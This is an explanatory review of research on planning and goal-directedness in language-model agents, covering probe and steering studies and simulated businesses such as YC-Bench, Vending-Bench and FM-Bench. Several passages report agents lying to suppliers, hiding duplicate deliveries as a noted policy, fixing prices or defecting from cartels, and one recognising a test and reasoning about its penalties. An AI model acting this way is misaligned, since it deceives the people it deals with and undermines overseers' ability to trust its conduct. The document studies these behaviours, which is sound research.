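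In one game from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, switching off the stored plan raised the abandonment rate from 0.00 to 1.00, while the rate of binding errors stayed at 0.00. Arjmandi ran each version three times but could calculate the abandonment rate for only two of the three runs without a stored plan.

The jump in the abandonment rate is less informative than it looks. With the store switched off, the agent never saw the plan Arjmandi judged it against. An agent will rarely follow a plan it hasn't seen, so a high abandonment rate was almost guaranteed. The agent may also have been pursuing the same goal in another way. A stronger test would be to show an agent the plan once and check whether it still followed the plan many steps later.

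The experiment didn't produce binding drift. Switching off the links between goals and objects made no difference, because other code still checked which object each action would affect. With both the links and these checks off, the agent never formed a plan, so drift couldn't be measured. Arjmandi, the study's only author, also reports that no version completed a level in 52 runs. It is reasonable to hypothesize that agents can lose a goal in these two ways, but the evidence doesn't yet show that the two occur separately in language-model agents.

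The practical idea of storing commitments outside the model has better evidence behind it. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on collecting or completing a requested number of items, with a program checking that each item is valid and distinct. Agents often repeated work, submitted duplicates or declared the task finished too early. In some settings, they completed no tasks with standard harnesses, but 25% to 50% with a harness that kept a list of unfinished work. The agents could evidently do enough of the individual steps, but they needed help to keep count and continue until they had finished.

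## Evidence from inside the models

If the agent in charge of the clothes shop orders 200 coats in early September, it may have worked out that they will sell in November, repeated an order from last year's records, or picked coats at random and been lucky. The order looks the same in each case. Mistakes are also ambiguous, because an agent that orders too late may not care about profit, or may wrongly believe that delivery takes three weeks. Researchers can settle some of these questions with more tests of behaviour, such as changing the delivery time and checking whether the order date moves. They have also looked for plans and goals in models' internal activity and found signs of both, but the plans they found cover only the next few moves or the next line of a poem.

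### Probes and interventions

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers. In the shop example, they could record the agent's activations every morning, label each recording with whether the agent ordered coats within the next month, and train a probe on half the recordings. If the probe does better than chance on the other half, the activations contain information about the coming order.

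That information need not be a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, although the task requires no planning. Probes can also detect information that the model never uses. In the shop, activations that encode today's date might predict the coat order even if the agent does not use the date. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from simpler facts in the activations.

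In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations and observe the effect on its output. They can copy in activations from a different run (patching) or strengthen or suppress a chosen pattern (steering). If the output changes as predicted, the model was using the information in those activations. A failed intervention is weaker evidence that the information isn't used, because the model may also hold it elsewhere. A successful intervention can also mislead, because a large change to the activations may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

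Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for saying that a model has planned a word without writing the plan down. Something inside the model must cause it to produce that word later (forward planning), and the same thing must cause it to choose earlier words that lead up to the planned one (backward planning). An agent running a shop would meet the second condition if its intention to buy coats in September made it save cash in August.

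### An agent in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, released in February 2026, combined behavioural tests with probes and interventions. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model whose public weights let researchers read its activations. It was given a text grid of walls and open squares, with its own position and the goal marked. On each turn it reasoned briefly and moved one square. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open space to mazes. A search program computed the optimal moves.

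The agent chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Walls made more difference than grid size, with 100% optimal moves in open grids and 66.6% in mazes. Reflecting the grids, rotating them, flipping them along the diagonal, or swapping the start with the goal doesn't make the task harder, and none of these changes significantly affected the agent's performance. This rules out some simple habits, such as a preference for moving right.

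The researchers used another set of grids to test how the agent dealt with subgoals. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that weren't optimal, 75% went towards the key. In a third version, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs, while an indifferent agent would have done so about half the time. It reached the goal less often than in matching grids with no key (71.4% against 75.5%), but with about 100 runs of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance.

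The researchers suspect that the agent learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. But the instructions may also have contributed, because even in grids with no door, they explained how keys work and stressed that the agent had to get the key before it could open a door.

The agent did much worse when fog hid the squares it hadn't yet seen. It retraced its steps unnecessarily and walked towards dead ends it already knew about. The more capable GPT-5.1 did the same. In their written reasoning, both models focused on the current position and did not consider their earlier moves. The researchers therefore used only fully visible grids for the main study, which removed the need for memory and exploration, both of which are required to run a shop.

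### Position, goal and intended moves

The researchers trained probes on activations from two moments, just before the model began to reason and just after it finished.

| What the probe had to predict | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What each square contains | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | Wrong by 3.2 steps on average | Wrong by 2.7 steps on average |
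| The next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| All of the next five moves | 7.3% correct | Lower than before reasoning |

Before the model began reasoning, its activations contained a blurred map of the grid. The probe usually labelled the goal's square correctly, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. It was much worse at locating walls.

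The map may explain some of the agent's mistakes. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map that the probe recovered. The researchers conclude that many failures came from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Behaviour alone can't distinguish between these two causes. But the 58% figure needs a baseline, because two of the four possible moves in an open grid often bring the agent closer to the goal, so many wrong moves would be right even on a random map. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the recovered map overall, at about 87% against 82.5%.

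The evidence for a plan is weaker than the evidence for a map. The probe for intended moves had to predict up to ten moves at once, so that it couldn't derive later moves from earlier ones. Its accuracy of 7.3% for five moves is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, but routes aren't random. If the probe could extract the rough positions of the agent and the goal, it could get several moves right just by predicting moves toward the goal. The researchers tested this by training larger probes, which should have been better at computing a route, and found no consistent improvement. This makes the alternative explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The routes were also short, averaging about five moves.

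After the model reasoned, its activations revealed more about its next move and less about the map and later moves. The researchers interpret this as a shift of focus towards the immediate action. Another possibility is that the model no longer needed to hold the route internally, because it could look back at its written reasoning.

The interventions did not show that the agent used the map. Each one replaced activations with those from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching a single layer did not change the agent's move in any of 456 attempts. Patching every layer changed it, but only when the patch was applied to the tokens that described the grid or to the last token before the move. Replacing everything the model computes from the description is close to showing it a different grid, so this result reveals little about an internal map or plan.

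### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known causal evidence of planning comes from poetry. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Patterns that stand for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although a model that writes one token at a time could have waited until the last word to look for a rhyme.

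*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when the researchers then suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed as well as the last word, because "like a" leads naturally to "rabbit" but not to "habit". This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. When Lindsey and colleagues injected the pattern for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break.

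Lindsey and colleagues found patterns representing planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tool may have missed some patterns. They describe their examples as proof that the planning mechanism exists but don't estimate how common it is.

Three studies from 2026 looked for the same mechanism in models with public weights, and seem at first to disagree. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines that end in one rhyme and lines that end in another, and added it at a single token. This changed the rhyme in nearly all the models, and Maar and colleagues concluded that this kind of planning is universal.

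In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) reached a narrower conclusion by comparing two places where a model might store a rhyme: the last word of the first line and the line break after it. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of all three families tested. But patching the line break changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where it succeeded 63% of the time at the best layer (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In the others, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it had almost no effect, while patching the last word of the first line worked well. These models had information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it there.

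Much of the disagreement is over what counts as planning. In most of the models Maar and colleagues studied, steering worked best at the last word of the first line. That word determines the rhyme, so changing its activations from "sing" to "light" may do little more than change the word that the model later attends to. A model that improvised, choosing its rhyme only at the end of the next line, would respond in the same way.

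Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen-3 models prepare for a rhyme as they write, by steering them towards a new rhyme and examining the words before it. In the larger models, steering often changed the final word, but the rest of the line didn't make the new rhyme any more likely. The largest model they studied this way, with 14 billion parameters, sometimes seemed to prepare a short phrase such as "in the night", but rarely a whole line. However, Maar and colleagues found that the words leading up to a rhyme made it more likely than chance in every model. That could result from preparation over the last few words, or from a shared topic, since a poem about night is likely to mention light anyway.

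Hanna and Ameisen found clearer evidence of planning, but over a shorter distance. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose correctly, and suppressing its internal patterns for "accountant" made it choose "an" less often. Smaller models often failed. Planning improved with size in this study, so the leading models of 2026 may look further ahead than any model outside researchers have been able to examine.

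### Looking further ahead

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used probes to find out how much of a model's written reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens, is settled in advance. They gave twelve kinds of task to Qwen3-32B and to a smaller model they had trained for the study. In one task, the model has to say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. The probe's accuracy stayed at chance until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped to over 90%. Xu and colleagues call this a myopic planning horizon.

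The counting result alone doesn't show that the model had no plan, because a model could plan to count without knowing the total in advance. Two other probes are more informative because they tested for signs of the procedure rather than the answer. The first was trained to predict upcoming tokens. In the specially trained model, the correct token was among the probe's top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy then declined, except in tasks with very regular reasoning. The second was trained to predict how long the reasoning would be. It was unreliable on most tasks, and where it did well, the length of the question already indicated the length of the reasoning. These results are evidence against a detailed plan, but a model could still have a rough outline that these probes would miss.

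Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, used a method that can detect something closer to an outline. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers found the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to use that word later. They could then list words the model was ready to use but hadn't written. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the list included "halfway" and "done", though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. The model was evidently tracking its progress through the task, which is useful for carrying out a plan, but this task had only five steps.

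The same method picked up traces of goals. In a model that researchers had trained to get high scores from a flawed scoring system, the words it found included "reward" and "bias". In another, trained to write malicious code, they included "secretly" and "trick". These words were easier to interpret because the researchers knew what they had trained the models to do. Finding an unknown goal would be harder, and the basic method covers only concepts that fit into a single token.

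Very few studies of this kind examine agents over many turns. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) reports that agents use more of their layers in later turns of a planning task. Layer use measures how much processing the model does, and an agent could do more processing without keeping any plan from one turn to the next.

### Where a plan for September could be stored

The shop agent needs a plan that lasts for thousands of actions, but the longest plans that interventions have confirmed last for one line of verse. Larger models may well plan further ahead internally, but a model computes its activations from the text in its context window, so a plan held only in activations is lost when the harness drops that text. Once the text from January is gone, an intention formed then can influence an order in September only if other text preserves it, such as a summary or a note in the scratchpad.

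The agent may also have no lasting plan. If it sees each morning that the supplier needs eight weeks and that winter is coming, it can work out from scratch in September that it should order coats. Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities without access to the model's activations by deleting the line about coats from the scratchpad in August and seeing whether the agent still places the order. If it does, they could change the supplier's delivery time as well, to check whether the agent is working out the date or just repeating last year's order.

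## Simulated businesses that run for months or a year

Researchers study how planning, strategic reasoning and goal-directedness work together by putting agents in charge of simulated businesses for a year or more of simulated time. Tests of one ability at a time don't show this. Agents are usually scored on how much money they have at the end. In an early test in 2025, every model failed badly in some runs. By September 2026, the best models ended the year with about 30 times their starting money, though some of them lied to suppliers. When an agent does badly, researchers can use its notes and actions to narrow down the cause.

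### How the abilities combine

In July, the agent running the clothes shop plans its September order of winter coats. The plan depends on predictions about others, for example that the supplier will deliver on time and that the rival won't start a price war. The agent places the order, writes down what it learns, and compares the shop's position with the owner's goal. If the shop is falling behind, the agent revises the plan. A sustained strategy consists of many such rounds, each starting where the previous one ended.

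A mistake at one stage can therefore undo good work at another. If the agent plans to stock up on sandals for November, accurate predictions and careful ordering only help it carry out a bad plan efficiently. If the plan is good but the agent misjudges its rival, unsold coats tie up cash the agent needs for its next plan.

Some lapses can also look like others. If the agent orders 20 coats instead of 200 and they sell out in a week, its notes will show only 20 coats sold in November, and it may later conclude that few people want coats. If it never records that the supplier delivered late in May, it will trust the same supplier in September. If it measures success by the number of items sold, it will count a ruinous price cut as a success and repeat it. Noticing every problem is no use if the agent keeps ordering as before.

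### A start-up with unreliable clients

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a simulated start-up with 200,000 dollars and eight employees, and a year to make as much money as they can. The company earns money only by completing contracts. Each contract has a set payment, amount of work and deadline, and the agent decides which employees to assign to it. Missing a deadline costs the company 35% of the advertised pay and damages its reputation. Every completed contract raises the salaries of the employees who worked on it, so the wage bill keeps growing.

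Long-term planning helps because clients reward loyalty. Completing contracts for a client builds its trust, which reduces the work its later contracts require, down to half at full trust. Working for one client slightly reduces the others' trust, so the agent does better to settle on one or two clients early, even if others offer more at first.

About a third of the clients at least triple the work once the agent accepts a contract, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. These clients pay competitively, so the agent can't recognise them by price and has to notice the jump in work or a pattern of failures. The agent sees only its last 20 turns and a scratchpad that it can update at any time.

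Twelve models had three runs each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 (from the Chinese company Zhipu AI) with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 with just over $1 million. Only two other models made a profit on average, and 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy. The leaders pulled ahead after about two months, when working repeatedly for one or two clients began to reduce their workload. Most of the others spread their contracts across more clients and never got much of a reduction.

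The three leaders also accepted contracts from bad clients at a quarter of the rate of the next-best model. Bad clients made up 32% of the market, and half of the models took their contracts more often than that share would predict. He and colleagues attribute 47% of bankruptcies to a failure to spot bad clients, but no whole number out of 14 bankruptcies gives 47%. The figure may instead describe failed contracts, which they also sorted by cause, and bad clients were the most common cause there too.

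### Sorting the failures by ability

He and colleagues compared the agents with a greedy routine that always accepts the highest-paying contract, assigns every employee to it and moves the clock forward. The routine doesn't plan, keep notes or check a client's history. An agent that beats it must be choosing clients or employees better.

Gemini 3 Flash behaved much like this routine. It repeated the same four commands every turn, and it accepted 12 contracts from bad clients and failed them all. It still came fifth, with an average of $394,000 and no bankruptcies. Seven models did worse even though Gemini 3 Flash showed little long-term planning or judgement about clients, so a lack of these can't fully explain their results. Many models made a more basic mistake, which was to assign too few or unsuitable employees to the work. This caused a substantial share of failed contracts in 7 of 11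 models, although the agents could look up exactly how fast each employee worked.

He and colleagues examined four models' notes and actions more closely.

| Model | Average final funds (dollars) | What its notes contained | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,270,000 | A list of bad clients, started by about turn 25, and success rates for each client | Mostly followed the notes, but accepted a contract from a listed client in August |
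| Gemini 3 Flash | 394,000 | About two entries per run | Repeated the same routine every turn |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 103,000 | A correct formula for meeting deadlines and a rule to take one contract at a time | Accepted four contracts on the next turn and averaged seven at once |
| Grok 4.20 | 14,000 | A warning that only a month's money was left | Accepted a contract from a client it had never succeeded with |

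Gemini 3 Flash failed to learn about its clients. Sonnet and Grok worked out what to do but then did something else, which could be a failure of goal-directedness or of plan execution.

Sonnet's case is less clear because every agent's instructions included "Run multiple tasks concurrently when possible". This was poor advice because an employee on two contracts works at half speed on each. Sonnet may have been following these instructions when it broke its own rule. Of the 17 failed contracts that He and colleagues analysed for Sonnet, seven would have succeeded with all eight employees on the job.

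The bad clients test only part of strategic reasoning. The agent has to infer something hidden about them, but they increase the work regardless of its strategy. In fact, He and colleagues define the whole simulation as a partially observable Markov decision process, which has only one decision-maker.

Spotting these clients didn't require much memory either. One command showed the agent its past successes and failures with each client, and the instructions recommended using it. An agent that kept accepting work from a client whose contracts it always failed was therefore not using information it could look up, even if it had taken no notes.

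### How much the scratchpad explains

He et al. call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success. Based on their figures, the rank correlation between how often the twelve models wrote notes and how much money they ended with is about 0.66. Without the top three models, it falls to about 0.33, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with nine models. Sonnet wrote notes more often than GLM-5 but ended with less than a tenth as much money. Stronger models may also take more notes because they are better at many things, in which case the notes would explain only part of their success.

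The content of the notes probably matters more than their number. Two-thirds of runs had no list of clients to avoid, and only 6 of the 30 runs in one part of the analysis had a list of clients to favour. To test this directly, researchers could give a weaker model Opus's notes at the start of its run and see whether its results improve.

He and colleagues instead let four models see more of their history. Three did best with 30 turns and GPT-5.4 with 20, and all four did worse when they saw more turns than that, which suggests that forgetting was not their main problem. GPT-5.4 Mini gained 123% from the first increase, but the size of that gain is uncertain because each setting had only three runs per model.

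Some harnesses manage memory for the agent. In *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the harness condenses long search results and passes each subtask's results to the next. The tasks are everyday jobs such as preparing a report, and agents couldn't complete them with this memory switched off. Agents evidently need to carry information forward, but when the harness does this for them, it is harder to measure how well they could do it themselves.

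### What three runs can support

Three runs per model are too few to rank models that finish close together. One of Opus's runs ended with $750,000, so the other two must have averaged about $1.5 million. Opus's $60,000 lead over GLM-5 is very weak evidence that it performs better, because its own runs differed by much more than that.

Bankruptcy rates are even less certain. If a model never goes bankrupt in three runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true bankruptcy rate is 0 to 71%. If it goes bankrupt in two of the three, the interval is 9% to 99%.

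The broad split between strong and weak models is more reliable. The top three had no bankruptcies in nine runs, while the rest had 14 in 27. He and colleagues also report that the relative differences between models were consistent across the three versions of the market. The four detailed accounts are evidence that a particular kind of failure can happen, but they don't show how often a model would repeat it.

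### Vending machines

The first well-known simulation of this kind, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), had a simpler business. An agent stocks a vending machine, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Every task is easy on its own, but one run uses more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini usually made a profit, but every model had runs that collapsed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in long digressions from which they rarely recovered. In one digression, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet imagined a cybercrime and emailed the FBI.

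The breakdowns had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, so Petersson suggests that memory limits didn't cause them. But models can still fail to use text that fits in the window. A model that keeps adding to its own digression may also be showing something like self-conditioning, although the results don't establish that.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version. The agent starts with 500 dollars and has a year to increase its bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge it or send something other than what they promised, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

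Scores have risen quickly. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over 8,000 dollars, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at just under 5,500. By late September, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 15,515 dollars. According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by negotiating persistently with suppliers or finding better suppliers.

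Agents still have room to improve, despite their higher scores. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about 63,000 dollars in the year, four times Astra's average. That figure isn't a person's actual result, so it doesn't show how well a human shopkeeper would do.

### Profit and conduct

Andon Labs also examines how agents make money. The table combines its leaderboard with its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which covers three models tested in September.

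| Model | Average balance, alone (dollars) | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | 10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and hid duplicate deliveries |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9,235 | Lied to suppliers, but refused to collude |
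| GPT-5.5 | 7,524 | Quoted prices accurately to suppliers |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one case, Opus 5.5 paid a supplier $1.35 per soda, then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00. The competing supplier matched the invented price.

The lie helped because Opus correctly anticipated how a supplier would respond to a competing offer, so it is evidence of strategic reasoning, though used dishonestly. Astra's result shows that an agent can reach the top score without such lies.

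A lower score can also reflect restraint. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. In one run it decided against fixing prices with a competitor because this was risky and probably broke the rules. Under the Vending-Bench 2 instructions, only the bank balance counts, so you can't tell from a low score whether an agent was unable to earn more or unwilling to do so dishonestly. Opus 4.8 also sometimes recognised that it was in a simulation and reasoned about what penalties its designers might have included, so it might behave differently in a real business.

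### Competing at the same location

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' vending machines at the same location. The agents can undercut one another, trade or cooperate, but each is scored on its own balance. In four games, GPT-6 Sol averaged 10,530 dollars and won three times, while Opus 5.5 averaged 8,094 and Grok 4.7 averaged 7,930. All three earned less than they did alone, where GPT-6 Sol was also well ahead. Its success here may not mean that it anticipated rivals better, because the bargaining and stock control that helped it alone would also help against competitors.

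The agents' conduct gives more direct evidence. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a game between GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and after the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

GPT-5.6 Sol had to predict that its rivals would accept the agreement and, at least briefly, keep to it. Against rivals that stay at 2.15, charging a cent less is close to a best response, because it attracts customers at almost no cost in profit. But the rivals can later cut their own prices or stop trusting GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether the trick was good strategy depends on what it cost over the rest of the year, which isn't clear from the quoted passage.

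Other models have tried to shape competition over longer periods. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to sell stock to a competitor, make it dependent on the supply and then dictate its prices. This involved both planning and strategic reasoning, since the first sales mattered mainly for the control they would bring later. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

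Conduct can change quickly between versions of a model. Opus 5 colluded whenever it had the chance, while Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. Misconduct can also persist through an agent's notes. Grok 4.7 wrote hiding duplicate deliveries into its notes as a policy, so the practice could continue after the original decision had dropped out of the context window.

### Twenty years in charge of a football club

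*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extended the horizon to 20 simulated years. Each agent manages one of 16 football clubs, which all start with the same budget. It buys players, negotiates contracts, invests in facilities and young players, and picks the team. The club's board can fire it. No club sees a player's true ability, and scouts give biased estimates. The seller's hidden asking price goes up after each rejected bid.

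A run has about 340 to 400 decision points. Each starts a new conversation with a summary of the current situation. The agent can look up past results, but only its notebook preserves its plans and reasons.

For a completed run, the score is

$$S = 18\ln\left(1+\frac{H}{60}\right) + 10\,\mathrm{sign}(V)\ln\left(1+\frac{|V|}{40}\right) + 6\ln\left(1+\frac{M}{80}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the number of points for honours, with 100 for each league title. If $H$ is negative, the formula uses zero. $V$ is the increase in the club's net worth and $M$ is the value of its squad, both in millions of credits and adjusted for inflation. The logarithms make each further success count for less. One title adds about 18 points to the score, while twenty add about 64.

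In the solo version, 15 models each played three runs against clubs managed by a fixed program. Claude Fable 5 had the highest average, 90.9, followed by Kimi K2.6 with 88.5. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged 36.9, well above the 17.1 of a careful hand-written routine. Six people who were new to the game also played. The board fired four of them, and the best scored 74.6.

In one version of the solo league, early success was a poor guide to how well a model could sustain a strategy, and a shorter test would have produced a different ranking. Models' positions after five years had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with their final positions, compared with 0.78 for positions after 15 years. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished twelfth.

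### The behaviour behind the football scores

Wang and colleagues measured several kinds of behaviour that might explain the scores.

| Behaviour | Claude Fable 5 | A weaker example | Rank correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term investments per season, years 2–16 and then 17–20 | 2.4, then 0.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 2.4, then 3.3 | −0.58 for the change |
| Idle cash as a share of the club's net worth | 80% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 196% | −0.50 |
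| Months left on a contract when renewal talks begin | 18 | Claude Opus 4.8: 10 | +0.45 |

The first and last rows are consistent with poor long-term planning. Gemini 3.5 Flash was still building facilities in year 19, too late for them to pay off, and Opus 4.8 often left less time to renew players' contracts. Fable 5 adjusted both decisions to the time remaining.

These correlations are suggestive, but they don't establish what makes a good manager. With 15 models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.52 to be statistically significant at the usual level. Only the correlation for change in investment does, and it would no longer be significant after a standard adjustment for testing six kinds of behaviour. The scoring rule also partly produces the correlation for idle cash, because it counts cash above three times the annual wage bill at only 30% of its value. All three correlations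 had the same sign in each version of the league, which makes pure chance less likely, but the versions aren't independent tests because the same models played in each.

The agents were particularly poor at working out how much sellers wanted. The median model made 30 offers for every player it signed, while Fable 5 made 9 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 73. A program that could see the hidden asking prices needed only one. No agent could match that without seeing the prices, so a statistical method that learned from the same rejected bids would be a better comparison. Still, Fable 5's result shows that most models could have done better.

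GPT-5.6 Sol mostly added to its notebook, which buried the current situation under old entries. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.7 Max rewrote theirs almost completely between seasons, so little of their plans survived. Fable 5 kept the outline of its strategy and updated the details. But GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth despite its cluttered notebook, and Haiku came last even though it rewrote its notes at a rate close to Fable's. So the stability of the notes alone is a poor measure of how good a strategy is.

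Opus 4.8 recorded a better plan in its notebook but didn't act on it, a gap similar to Sonnet 4.6's in the start-up simulation. When the models later competed in one league, Opus wrote in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players, and in year 19 that it should invest its reserves in young ones. It still finished with about 2.1 billion credits in idle cash.

### When the models compete in one league

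Wang and colleagues also put all 15 models and one scripted manager in the same league for 20 years. Fable 5 won again, with a score of 76.3, but Kimi K2.6 fell from second to ninth and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from ninth to third. The solo and shared rankings have a rank correlation of about 0.58, based on the published scores.

The ranking could have changed because some models are better at dealing with rivals than at managing alone. It could also have changed by luck, because the shared league had only one run, and four models' solo scores varied by more than 20 points between runs. Repeating the shared league would show whether the same models consistently rise and fall.

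In the shared league, ten models won the title at least once, and the champion kept it in only 2 of 19 seasons. In the four highest-scoring solo runs, one club dominated without interruption until the end. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to rivals that adapt and bid for the leader's players. But most rivals in the shared league were also far stronger managers, judging by their solo scores, than the hand-written routine they replaced. Strong managers might split the titles even if none of them reasoned about the others.

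Fable 5 made more transfer offers in the shared league, averaging 4.6 per season compared with 0.5 in the solo version. Gemini 3 Flash made about five times as many offers as Fable 5 in the shared league and led the table in year five, but it started its notebook over at each crisis. The board eventually fired it twice, and it finished thirteenth. It seems to have competed well in the short term without a sustained strategy.

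### Finding the cause of a low balance

As in the clothes shop example, a final balance can't show which ability failed. In the start-up simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both lost money on average and went bankrupt in two of three runs, but they evidently failed in different ways. Sonnet wrote detailed notes, ignored some of them and took on seven contracts at once. Gemini almost never wrote notes and took one contract at a time.

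An agent's result is easier to interpret when it is broken into parts. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), from Alibaba, gives agents several online stores to run for a year and scores 18 models on seven measures, including final assets, and no model dominates. Customers and suppliers follow fixed rules, and a language model only puts the suppliers' decisions into words. The fixed rules remove one source of luck, but they also prevent suppliers from inventing new tactics in response to the agent. *Business Arena* (2026) separately measures which opportunities were available and which the agent took. This would distinguish an agent that had few chances to make money from one that missed its chances, although a missed chance could still reflect either poor planning or a lack of effort.

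The most direct approach would be to do one part of the model's work for it and see how much the balance improves, as researchers have done with hidden opponents in card games. In the start-up simulation, researchers could label the bad clients from the first day. If Gemini 3 Flash then did nearly as well as Opus 4.6, its main problem would have been identifying those clients. If it still spread its contracts among many clients, it would probably also have a planning problem. For Sonnet, researchers could make the software enforce the model's own rule of taking one contract at a time, and also run the model without the conflicting instruction.

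Comparing an agent with a replacement shows how much of its result was due to the agent. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does this in a market where eight companies compete for 500 simulated days. It compares each agent with a reference policy that runs the same company under the same economic conditions, against the same other agents. All the agents can adapt, so the comparison also covers the effect on rivals. In 27 main runs with eight language-model agents, most agents had negative average returns, and some made gains for their own company while the market as a whole lost money. The method is good at separating an agent's contribution from a lucky starting position, but identifying which ability produced a gain or loss would still require looking at the agent's decisions.

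## Observations of agents doing real work

Companies have now let agents run real shops, haggle over second-hand goods and do AI research. The designers of a simulated shop decide in advance which suppliers will cheat and how customers will respond to prices, but customers in a real shop do things nobody planned for, and mistakes there cost someone money.

These trials rarely allow a fair comparison between agents. Usually one agent does the job once, and its operators change the model, the tools and the instructions along the way, so nobody can tell how a different agent would have done with the same customers. Much of the evidence is also self-reported, since Anthropic described its own shop and marketplace, and OpenAI graded its own research agents. Such trials can show that a failure happens, but they give little idea of how often.

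### A shop in an office

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for paying. They nicknamed the agent Claudius and told it to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It could search the web, order stock, set prices, keep notes and chat with customers, who were Anthropic employees. People from Andon Labs stocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

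The shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the mistakes in enough detail to suggest which abilities failed, although most of the mistakes have more than one possible explanation.

| What Claudius did | Failure it suggests | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind | Goal-directedness | It meant to order the drink but lost track of the request |
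| It quoted prices for metal cubes without researching them, and sold them at a loss | Goal-directedness, since it could have looked up the cost | Poor tools for keeping track of costs |
| It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out | Strategic reasoning | It gave the customer's remark too little weight |
| It gave discounts, and sometimes free goods, to people who pressed for them | Strategic reasoning | Its training to be helpful |
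| It announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days | Goal drift | It lost the decision from its notes |

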